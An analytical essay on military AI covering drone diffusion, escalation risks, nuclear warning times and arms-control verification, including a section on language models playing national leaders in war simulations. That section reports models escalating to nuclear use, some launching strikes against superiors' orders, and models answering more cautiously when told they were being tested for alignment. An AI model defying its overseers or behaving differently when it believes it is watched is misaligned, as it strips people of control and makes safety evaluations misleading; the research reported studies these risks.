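Being first with a cheap guidance module does not give a country much of a lead. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks. Encrypting the software slows copying considerably, but Ukrainian developers build much of that software from open-source programs and existing vision models, which Russian developers can also download. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia carried a type of Nvidia chip that the company does not sell to Russia but that is apparently easy to find on the resale market. Ukraine began using AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and by July 2026 Russia seemed to be testing a drone that needed even less human help.

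Recent combat data is harder to copy, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect it to be the bottleneck. An army that sends combat video back to its developers therefore has an advantage over one that is not fighting. This favours Ukraine and Russia over the United States in drone warfare, and all three over China.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues more generally that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much each unit costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. If both are low, everyone adopts the innovation and the first user soon loses its lead. Few can follow if both are high, and even the inventor may fail to benefit. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy mostly saw aircraft as scouts and support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies made the carrier the main striking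 weapon of the Pacific war.

The guidance module costs less than many phones, and a soldier can learn to use it in a day, so Horowitz's theory predicts that it will spread to small states and armed groups as well as great powers. Any one country's advantage from such modules should be brief, but an army that refuses to adopt them could suffer badly. Countries therefore have a reason to keep up, though this is a weaker motive for racing than the hope of lasting superiority.

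Decision support, by contrast, adds to the strength of countries that are already strong. Maven's thousand targets a day were useful because the United States also had satellites to find them and aircraft and missiles to hit them. A poor country with the same software would have a long list of targets and few weapons to hit them with.

It also demands a great deal of reorganisation. Someone has to connect the databases, correct old entries and train enough people to question what the software proposes. The United States is probably the most experienced user of such systems, yet its analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the target database. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that in 2017 he could already barely find people to fill such posts. Buying a better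 model would not fix that shortage, and a rival that stole the model would still need its own trained people.

Large swarms, if they become workable, could fall somewhere in between. Each drone may be cheap, but an army would need thousands of them, and its officers would have to learn to command a swarm without directing each drone.

Some of the benefit goes to countries that make the parts. According to CSIS, China has banned sales of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, which has influenced how Ukrainian companies develop their weapons. A country with that much control over motors, cameras and batteries can expand its own forces quickly and slow the growth of another country's, even if it was not the first to build a self-steering drone.

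## Do faster and more autonomous forces make war harder to stop?

Even if no country keeps a lead in military AI for long, several could have forces that react faster than their leaders can think. This could cause an unwanted war in three ways. Automated weapons on opposing sides could start fighting each other before anyone can intervene. Leaders could have so little time to check a warning that they strike too early. Or software could become so good at finding submarines and mobile missiles that a government fears losing its nuclear weapons if it waits. The evidence is strongest for the danger of leaders having too little time, but there is also good evidence that a clash is easier to stop when the only losses are machines.

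### Machines that react to machines

Altmann and Sauer fear that hostile swarms could set each other off in a crisis. If two rival navies sent swarms of armed drone boats into a disputed strait, five things would have to happen for the boats to start a war:

1. Both navies let their boats fire without asking anyone.
2. The software on one boat mistakes something harmless for an attack and fires.
3. Boats on the other side fire back, and the first side's boats answer.
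4. The shooting grows before an officer on either side can stop it.
5. Each government concludes that the other attacked on purpose and orders something bigger.

Whether the shooting grows depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If each shot draws 0.8 shots in reply on average, the exchange dies out after about five shots. If each draws 1.5 and a reply takes two seconds, the two sides will have fired more than 110 shots within 20 seconds. A rule that boats may fire only when fired on would make the first mistaken shot less likely, but it would not help end the exchange that followed.

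Nobody knows which of these numbers is realistic. The last of the five steps is the most doubtful, because even if software started a skirmish in seconds, people would still decide whether to turn it into a war, and they could take hours to decide. They would be under much more pressure if the boats had killed sailors, or if an admiral expected to lose the rest of the fleet by waiting. There is no known case of two countries' autonomous weapons setting each other off.

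### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents". He did not mean that they are frequent, only that they follow from how the system works. Two features together make a system prone to them:

- **Interactive complexity.** Parts of the system affect each other in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators can't see at the time.
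- **Tight coupling.** One event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in.

A nuclear power station is complex and can fail very fast. A university is also complex, but a timetable error there can usually wait a few days. Dams can fail very fast too, though engineers understand how water behaves. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, and the operators made things worse by cutting the flow of cooling water.

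The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had a similar accident in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when it shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The software had classed the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria broad enough to fit many objects. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have connected it directly to other units, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The crew might well have held fire if any one of these things had been different. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery mistook an American fighter for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, even though the army already knew about the danger.

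Maas applies Perrow's theory to military AI and concludes that many uses of it will remain prone to normal accidents, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. When the Tornado was lost, for example, people controlled the launch but knew little about the target beyond what the software showed them. AI could add to the problem because a trained model's errors are hard to foresee and an enemy will try to cause them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), recent Chinese war games have practised ways to "break intelligence" by distorting what the other side's AI perceives. Armed forces that skip tests to get ahead of a rival would presumably have more such accidents.

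Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers, whose crews run a complex and tightly coupled system with remarkably few disasters. They do it by practising constantly and letting even junior sailors halt a landing. Armies could adopt the same habits for AI, but they can't practise against a rival's secret software.

An accident does not have to lead to war. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. Iran did not go to war with the United States over it.

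### Leaders with only minutes to decide

A leader who hears that missiles are on their way will want to check the report against other sensors. But if the report is true, waiting could let the attack destroy the country's own missiles before they are launched. The less time there is, the more the decision depends on the first report. AI Frontiers adds that leaders tend to fixate on the first ideas proposed. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its early days, but President Kennedy's advisers had time to drop them.

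Warning systems have traditionally given leaders 15 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack. AI Frontiers predicts that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to steer around defences, will cut this to less than ten minutes. That may be too pessimistic for countries with good satellites, because these can still detect the heat of the launch. Gliders mainly delay detection by ground radar and make their targets harder to identify.

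False alarms have happened often enough that having less time to check a warning is a serious problem. In November 1979, screens at American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused the Soviet satellite warning system to show five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In both cases, people had the few minutes they needed to assess the warning.

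AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a leader has ten minutes, and officers need eight to compare the satellite and radar data. If software does the comparison in one minute, the leader has nine minutes to think instead of two. Better analysis might also have recognised the sunlight that the Soviet warning system mistook for missile launches in 1983. This is a strong argument for using AI in early warning, provided people still notice when the software is wrong.

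People may fail to overrule a machine that is wrong. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. It also warns that commanders could pick from a software-generated list of responses and overlook options that are not on it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile alert to be false, knew that his warning system was new and had flaws. An officer whose system had been right for ten years would find it much harder to overrule.

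### Nuclear forces that cannot hide

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles allow a government to wait in a crisis, because they are hard for a rival to find and destroy. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and believes that 10 surviving launchers would be enough to deter an attack. A rival that can find and destroy half of them would still face 50. To leave fewer than 10, it would have to destroy more than 90 at almost the same moment.

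Tracking therefore has to be nearly perfect before a disarming strike makes sense. But the launchers' owner can start to fear such a strike much earlier, because it doesn't know how many launchers the rival has found. The owner might scatter them, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. The last two would make a false alarm much more dangerous. The owner could also build more missiles, which would look to the rival like preparation for an attack.

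Small arsenals are the most exposed to a first strike. AI Frontiers points out that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700 American ones, not counting retired warheads. This deterrence works only if enough of the 600 would survive one.

Hunting for mobile missiles has improved. In 1991, American aircraft searched for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. In 2026, American drones circled over Iran and tried to destroy hidden missiles before their crews could fire them. AI Frontiers reports that one military analysis called the result a "90-second war". But American drones could not circle over China or Russia this way, and even over Iran the hunt went on for months.

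During the Cold War, the United States often managed to track Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union responded by giving them longer-range missiles and keeping many of them in protected waters close to home. The change was expensive but did not lead to a war.

A conventional attack could also hit nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association fears that autonomous weapons might strike sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response. It writes that India attacked such sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan. India denied hitting a nuclear storage site, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

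### Language models as national leaders

Since nobody can stage a real nuclear crisis as an experiment, several researchers have asked language models to play the leaders.

The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight imaginary countries dealing with each other over 14 days. In each simulation, one language model played all eight, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

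Every model built up its armed forces in every situation, although each could have disarmed instead. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral situation, only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but its eight countries took hundreds of actions per simulation, so each simulation averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20. One explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results.

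Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in *Nuclear Deployed*. Most of the models took a catastrophic action in between 13% and 99% of their runs. Fujimoto and Benz note that some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their superiors' orders. But each simulation put a single AI agent under pressure, with no rival leader, and only half the scenarios concerned war. The results are therefore more relevant to whether an AI agent obeys orders than to how two countries go to war.

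In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced their intended moves and then secretly chose their actual ones, so they could bluff. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a move with a more violent one and revealed this only to the side that had made the move. These accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

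| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is out of only 14 games, with the game each model played against itself counted twice. The 14% for GPT-5.2 represents two games. In both, the model chose a less extreme step, but a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war.

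Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 or so available options were concessions.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline marked the end of the game, when the side that was behind would lose. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result is not direct evidence that having too little time is dangerous. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed.

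The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% for most models.

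The two results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions while Payne counted whole games. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, two leaders who made 16 decisions each, about the average length of Payne's games, would have a 48% chance of at least one nuclear attack, still well below what Payne found. The rest of the gap may exist because Payne's games had an opponent who hit back and always ended with a declared winner.

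The answers were also inconsistent. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some of its five attempts and something milder in the others, so an officer who asked only once would not see the inconsistency.

Models also answer differently when they are told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 21 to 7. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian deaths were the most important factor for 12 when it was added. A reassuring safety test result may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave in a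 military headquarters.

These experiments don't show what would happen in a real crisis, because the models made decisions that people now make. A president can phone the other leader, ask for another opinion or stall, and has a family that might die. The experiments are more informative about AI as an adviser, but even for that they need human players for comparison, which Jensen and colleagues did not have. They cite an earlier war game by Lamparth and others, set in a crisis between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

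### Would a government let a machine decide?

AI Frontiers argues that no government will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train one on, and an enemy could try to trick it. Leaders also don't want to give up the most important decision they could face. In China, Xi Jinping alone holds that authority. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects would probably not appear there. American law also calls for a person to stay involved, and several governments have pledged to keep one involved.

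The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter that could pass on the launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. According to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

The argument is convincing about the launch itself, but less so when AI Frontiers adds that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. A leader with six minutes may not have formed a judgment yet, and may know only what the software has selected. Some American staff involved in the Minab strike reportedly trusted their software too much, even without the pressure of a nuclear attack. The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to the network that serves its other forces, so software that sorts information for ordinary battles could affect what a president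 sees.

### Shooting down a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with two men aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses the two cases to introduce a theory of "remote-controlled restraint". According to the theory, losing a drone makes leaders less angry than losing a crew and gives them less reason to weaken the enemy's forces. The loss of a drone is also easier to hide, because there is no captured pilot to show on television.

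Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* describes war games in which teams of national-security professionals responded to a rival shooting down an American military aircraft. Teams were randomly assigned to lose either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and the crisis was otherwise the same. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and no team that lost a drone did.

The theory also fits June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. But Trump approved a strike on Iran before calling it off, so restraint was far from guaranteed.

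The war games are better evidence about real command than the experiments with language models, because people made the decisions. However, Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as Lin-Greenberg's players did. The games also involved a single aircraft, whereas a government that lost 500 drones in an afternoon might see that as the start of a war.

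In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg agrees with people who fear drones that they widen the range of situations in which leaders are willing to use force, but he says the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate. Whether this makes war less likely overall depends on how many more clashes occur and how much less likely each one is to escalate. If ten clashes between drones replace two between crewed aircraft, the danger falls only if each drone clash is less than a fifth as likely to escalate as each crewed one.

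His findings make a runaway fight between machines less worrying, since a government that has lost only drone boats has a good reason to stop. They do little to reduce the worry about false nuclear alarms, because a leader who receives one expects enormous numbers of people to die.

### How to test the danger of haste

The danger that people will have too little time to decide has the strongest support, because parts of it have already happened. Warning systems have reported attacks that did not exist, and a Patriot crew with about a minute to decide killed two allied airmen. A fight between autonomous weapons that escalates beyond human control is plausible but has no known precedent. Better tracking of nuclear forces seems more likely to intensify the arms race than to start a sudden war, because a government that fears for its missiles can build more of them or hide them better.

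An experiment could test how dangerous haste is. Researchers could give serving officers from several countries the same false alarm, allowing some 20 minutes to assess it and others five. Within each group, some would see only the sensor data, and others would also have an AI adviser that wrongly confirmed the attack. If the officers with five minutes and a mistaken adviser recognised the false alarm as often as everyone else, there would be much less reason to fear haste. If two countries' autonomous craft ever fought a battle that grew before anyone could stop it, a runaway fight between machines would become the danger with the most evidence behind it.

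## Can limits be defined, checked and agreed between rivals?

A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch is easy to write but almost impossible to check. A cap on the number of armed drones would be easier to check, but an army that depends on drones would not accept a low one. Most proposed limits on military AI have one of these two problems, though some limits have much better prospects than others. The great powers have not yet agreed on any that is legally binding.

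### Why some limits hold

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, starts from the record of older weapons and argues that a limit is likely to succeed if states want it and it is feasible.

How much states want to limit a weapon depends on its military value to them and on how horrible they find it, including its cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and risk of starting a war. When the two conflict, states usually give more weight to military value. Almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, yet nine states keep nuclear weapons, which would cause far more suffering.

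Feasibility depends on four things:

- **A clear line.** Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances.
- **The ability to obey.** Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.
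- **The ability to check.** Each side needs some way of knowing what the other is doing, through inspectors or its own satellites and spies.
- **A small number of states.** Two superpowers could settle most nuclear questions between themselves. A cheap weapon that anyone can build needs many more signatures.

Most limits hold because each side fears retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They conclude that whether a limit is legally binding makes little difference. The ban on gas was binding in 1914 and failed, while the United States and the Soviet Union had no formal agreement on anti-satellite weapons but showed restraint in deploying them.

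The framework explains the past better than it predicts the future. Once a ban has held for decades, it is easy to say that the weapon was never very useful, but nobody knew in 1914 how useful gas would be, and armed forces are just as unsure about much of military AI. The framework also implies that states will most readily give up the weapons that matter least to an arms race. Caps are a partial answer to this problem, because states can agree to limit a weapon they value too highly to ban if each side can count what the other has. Washington and Moscow accepted equal caps on long-range missiles, most recently in New START.

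### Three candidates

Applying the framework to three possible limits gives very different results.

| | AI in nuclear launch decisions | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | All military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of what states would give up** | Low for most | Moderate, and perhaps rising | Enormous |
| **Clear line** | Clear for the final order, unclear for the advice behind it | Fairly clear, with hard cases | None |
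| **Ability to obey** | High | Software may misidentify targets | Low |
| **Ability to check** | Almost none | Very low | None |
| **States needed** | Nine, above all three | Dozens | Nearly all |

Leaders would give up very little by promising to keep AI out of the final nuclear decision, since hardly any of them want to hand it over. Few people are involved in that decision, so a government can be fairly sure of keeping its own promise. But the promise would not cover what happens before the order. A president who personally approves a launch has kept it even if software chose which warnings and options the president saw. A rule covering that software would be more useful but much harder to write.

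The second candidate, which Scharre also suggests, is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with the Geneva Conventions, has asked governments to adopt such a ban. It would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration. The moral case is strong, but armies may value weapons that target people more than Scharre expects. Drones in Ukraine already hunt individual soldiers, mostly with a pilot steering, and a commander whose pilots keep losing the signal would like a drone that could complete the attack without one.

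Hard cases would come up quickly. Russian assault troops often ride motorcycles, so a drone that attacks vehicles would also attack individual soldiers. A state could also break the rule by accident if its software mistook a farmer's cart for a military truck. Governments would have to decide whether such a mistake counted as a violation, and the example of 1940 suggests that an enemy might respond before they had decided.

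A ban on all military AI fails nearly every test of a workable limit. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". There is no agreed definition of AI, and such a ban would cover software that sorts recruits' applications as well as software that aims missiles. The comparison is also slightly encouraging, because states did regulate particular uses of engines and chemistry, with mixed success. The leading military powers met 18 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control.

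A definition can also be so narrow that it limits nothing. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it characterised by five features: they are lethal, no person intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving anything up. The American policy on autonomous weapons is too broad instead. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

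The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided some of these problems by covering any laser designed to blind people permanently, regardless of its power. The ban has held so far, but a laser's purpose is fairly easy to infer from its design, whereas a drone's software can serve several purposes at once.

### An inspector and a drone

The neutron detector could distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25 because the two missiles differed physically, and Soviet crews could not have converted one into the other overnight. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't can have the same airframe, camera and processor, and differ only in software.

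Suppose inspectors visit a depot with 500 drones and confirm that each needs an operator's approval to attack. After they leave, ten technicians load software that lets the drones attack autonomously. At two minutes per drone, they finish all 500 in 100 minutes. As Lamberth and Scharre point out, updating software is far quicker than building another missile, so inspectors could confirm only what the drones could do that day.

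Inspectors would also learn secrets that a rival could exploit. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this as an obstacle to arms control in general. The problem is especially bad for AI, because someone who has studied a drone's vision software may be able to design camouflage that it can't recognise, and the owner would not find out until the drones missed their targets.

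How good the checks must be depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Let *G* be what a state gains from cheating if nobody notices, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance that the other side catches it. Cheating does not pay if

pL ≥ (1 − p)G, or p ≥ G/(G + L)

| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 36 | 9 | 80% |

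These numbers are illustrative, but the top row resembles the nuclear promise, because a government gains little by secretly letting a machine decide on a launch. The risk of a leak or a defector might be enough to deter it. The bottom row is closer to autonomous weapons in a war where jamming is common and pilots are scarce.

Governments also ask how much they would suffer if a rival cheated. If China secretly automated its nuclear launch decision, an American president would have more reason to fear a Chinese false alarm, but would not be at a disadvantage for having kept the promise not to automate. But an army whose drones all waited for human approval could lose a battle to one whose drones did not. Jervis described this fear of exploitation, and it explains why two governments might make the nuclear promise without inspections but refuse to make the one about drones.

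### Five ways to check, and what is wrong with each

Altmann and Sauer's "glass box" would keep a secure record of what a weapon sensed and what its operator ordered in each attack. But most attack drones destroy themselves, along with any recorder aboard. The operator's station could keep the record instead, but AI guidance is useful because it lets a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts the link to the station. The station's record would then show which target the pilot marked but not whether the drone hit that target or chose another. A state could also claim to have lost an embarrassing record, and some records really would be lost in a war.

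A record would be most useful for larger craft that return to base, or for investigating a single clash in peacetime. If an American drone boat sank a Chinese one, Washington could use the record to show whether a person had ordered the shot, provided Beijing trusted the record.

**Continuous monitoring and locked hardware.** Lamberth and Scharre describe devices that would stay on a weapon and alert inspectors whenever someone changed its software. They warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off the alert and look like a breach of the agreement. Another option is to put the required code, such as a demand for an operator's approval, in a chip that nobody can rewrite. Technicians in the depot could then get around the requirement only by replacing the chip. Neither method helps with drones that the owner never declared.

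Researchers are also working on ways to confirm that a program has some property without revealing the rest of it. These methods would ease the problem of secrecy, but an inspector would still have to know that the program tested was the one in the weapon.

States could limit things that satellites and inspectors can see, such as weight, range or payload, instead of regulating software. Cold War treaties limited all missiles of a certain kind, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because it was easier to count them all than to work out which ones were nuclear. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, including those that a pilot steers.

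Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024 and could not have given them up under such a ban. Small drones are also easy to hide, and a factory that makes farm drones can also make military ones. Limits on numbers look more promising for large craft, such as robot submarines and pilotless combat aircraft, which are expensive, slow to build and harder to hide. If China and the United States each accepted a cap of 200 pilotless combat aircraft, they could keep improving the software but could not field more aircraft than that. The Pentagon would probably object, since it wants such aircraft partly to offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles.

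**Limits on places and behaviour.** Horowitz and Scharre's proposed agreement on incidents between autonomous craft is one example. Lamberth and Scharre add that rules could specify how an armed vessel must signal before it uses force. These limits are the easiest of the five to verify, because a captain can watch what a vessel does. But a vessel's good behaviour in peacetime is weak evidence of how it will behave in wartime, because its owner can change that behaviour with a software update. Observation also doesn't work for software that rivals can't watch in operation, including any software inside a nuclear headquarters.

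**Limits on computing hardware.** Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from few suppliers and are much easier to track than code. Lamberth and Scharre consider limiting access to these chips an especially promising way to restrict the most advanced AI. But such limits weaken over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy at image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, and anyone who steals the model can copy it.

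Chip limits therefore work better for large models than for drones. They might slow a rival's development of AI that plans campaigns or finds weaknesses in computer networks, but they would hardly affect a Ukrainian guidance module that costs $50 to $100. Lamberth and Scharre mainly want the United States to use its hold on the chip industry to deny China the hardware, which is not a mutual limit.

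The easiest limits to check are those on how ships behave and how many large craft each side has. These limits would not cover most of the software that worries people, but they could still be worth having. For example, a rule that keeps two navies' drone boats a mile apart would make a fight that escalates out of control less likely, even if neither navy knew anything about the other's code.

### Few agreements have had inspectors

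States have often signed arms control agreements without any means of checking them. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database, by how compliance is checked. In the strictest group, an independent body has access and can confirm that states are complying. In the next, states report on themselves. A third group provides only for consultation when someone has a concern. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

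New agreements with independent verification peaked at 17 in the 1990s. States concluded none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues call this decline the "Great Expiry".

The figures show what agreements provide for, not whether states obeyed them. Some verified limits have collapsed, while others, including the ban on blinding lasers, have lasted without verification. The figures also give a minor regional pact the same weight as a treaty that abolished thousands of missiles. The drop after the 1990s may partly reflect success, since states that already had inspections for chemical weapons did not need a second treaty on them.

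Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the peak that fit together poorly. They write that verification requires mutual trust at a time of mutual vulnerability, but also that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The timing suggests that good relations mattered more than fear. Fear was greater in the early 1980s than in the 1990s, but most of the inspections came after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and the Cold War had ended. If so, a frightening incident involving military AI might not lead to inspections unless relations between Washington and Beijing also improved.

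The study's most worrying comparison is with biological weapons, which also come from civilian technology and are easy to hide. The ban on them still has no inspections, because talks on adding verification failed in 2001. Military AI could likewise end up with a treaty that has voluntary reports but no inspectors. People who expect China to cheat would see such a treaty as worse than none.

### Votes, summits and a night in Geneva

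In the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto, large majorities have supported action on autonomous weapons. A resolution in December 2023 passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both resolutions, and Russia voted against them. In November 2025, 156 states supported a third resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and five opposed it, including Russia and, this time, the United States.

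These resolutions called for reports and consultations and did not limit any weapon, so states gave up little by voting for them. The votes are still good evidence of how isolated the opponents are. The American vote probably changed because the government did, since the weapons had changed much less in the year between the votes.

The United States and China, the two countries whose rivalry matters most, have also become less willing to endorse even non-binding texts at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Both endorsed the main document of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the one from the third, in February 2026. The summits have still given officials a place to compare rules and training.

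Only the CCW talks could have produced a binding treaty with the great powers in the room. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Its last ban on a weapon was the one on blinding lasers in 1995. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.)

Supporters of a treaty hoped to start formal negotiations at the convention's review conference in November 2026. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict mandate. The Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group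 Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports, a number equal to about three-quarters of the convention's membership.

Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States said it preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

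Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last night. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the changes he describes are specific:

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain |
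| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. A group of government experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

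The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it both a "significant achievement" and a glass half full or half empty.

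The experts' new mandate is a small formal advance, because it lets them write an instrument, while their 2023 mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument". But any state can still block the instrument in 2028, and nothing in Russia's or America's behaviour suggests that they would allow a binding text.

The fight over the word "negotiate" may also have mattered less than the diplomats thought. If Lamberth and Scharre are right that legal force makes little difference, a clear voluntary rule that the great powers expected each other to follow would be more useful than a binding one full of exceptions. On that view, losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" that night was worse, because without it the experts could spend two years on a text that only restates existing law. Legal force still has some value. Morrow's study suggests that courts and parliaments can keep a democracy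 complying for a while after its opponent has stopped, although someone who fears a one-sided treaty would see that as a drawback.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Many people who have given up on a global treaty hope for a deal between the two leading AI powers. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in Beijing in the summer of 2026 that a global convention was unrealistic for now. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Geiss proposed a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, to be defined by scientists, and wanted the United States and China to take it up. Zhou Bo, the now-retired Chinese officer who argued for confidence-building measures in 2020, said at the same event that the two countries should lead instead of waiting for Europe.

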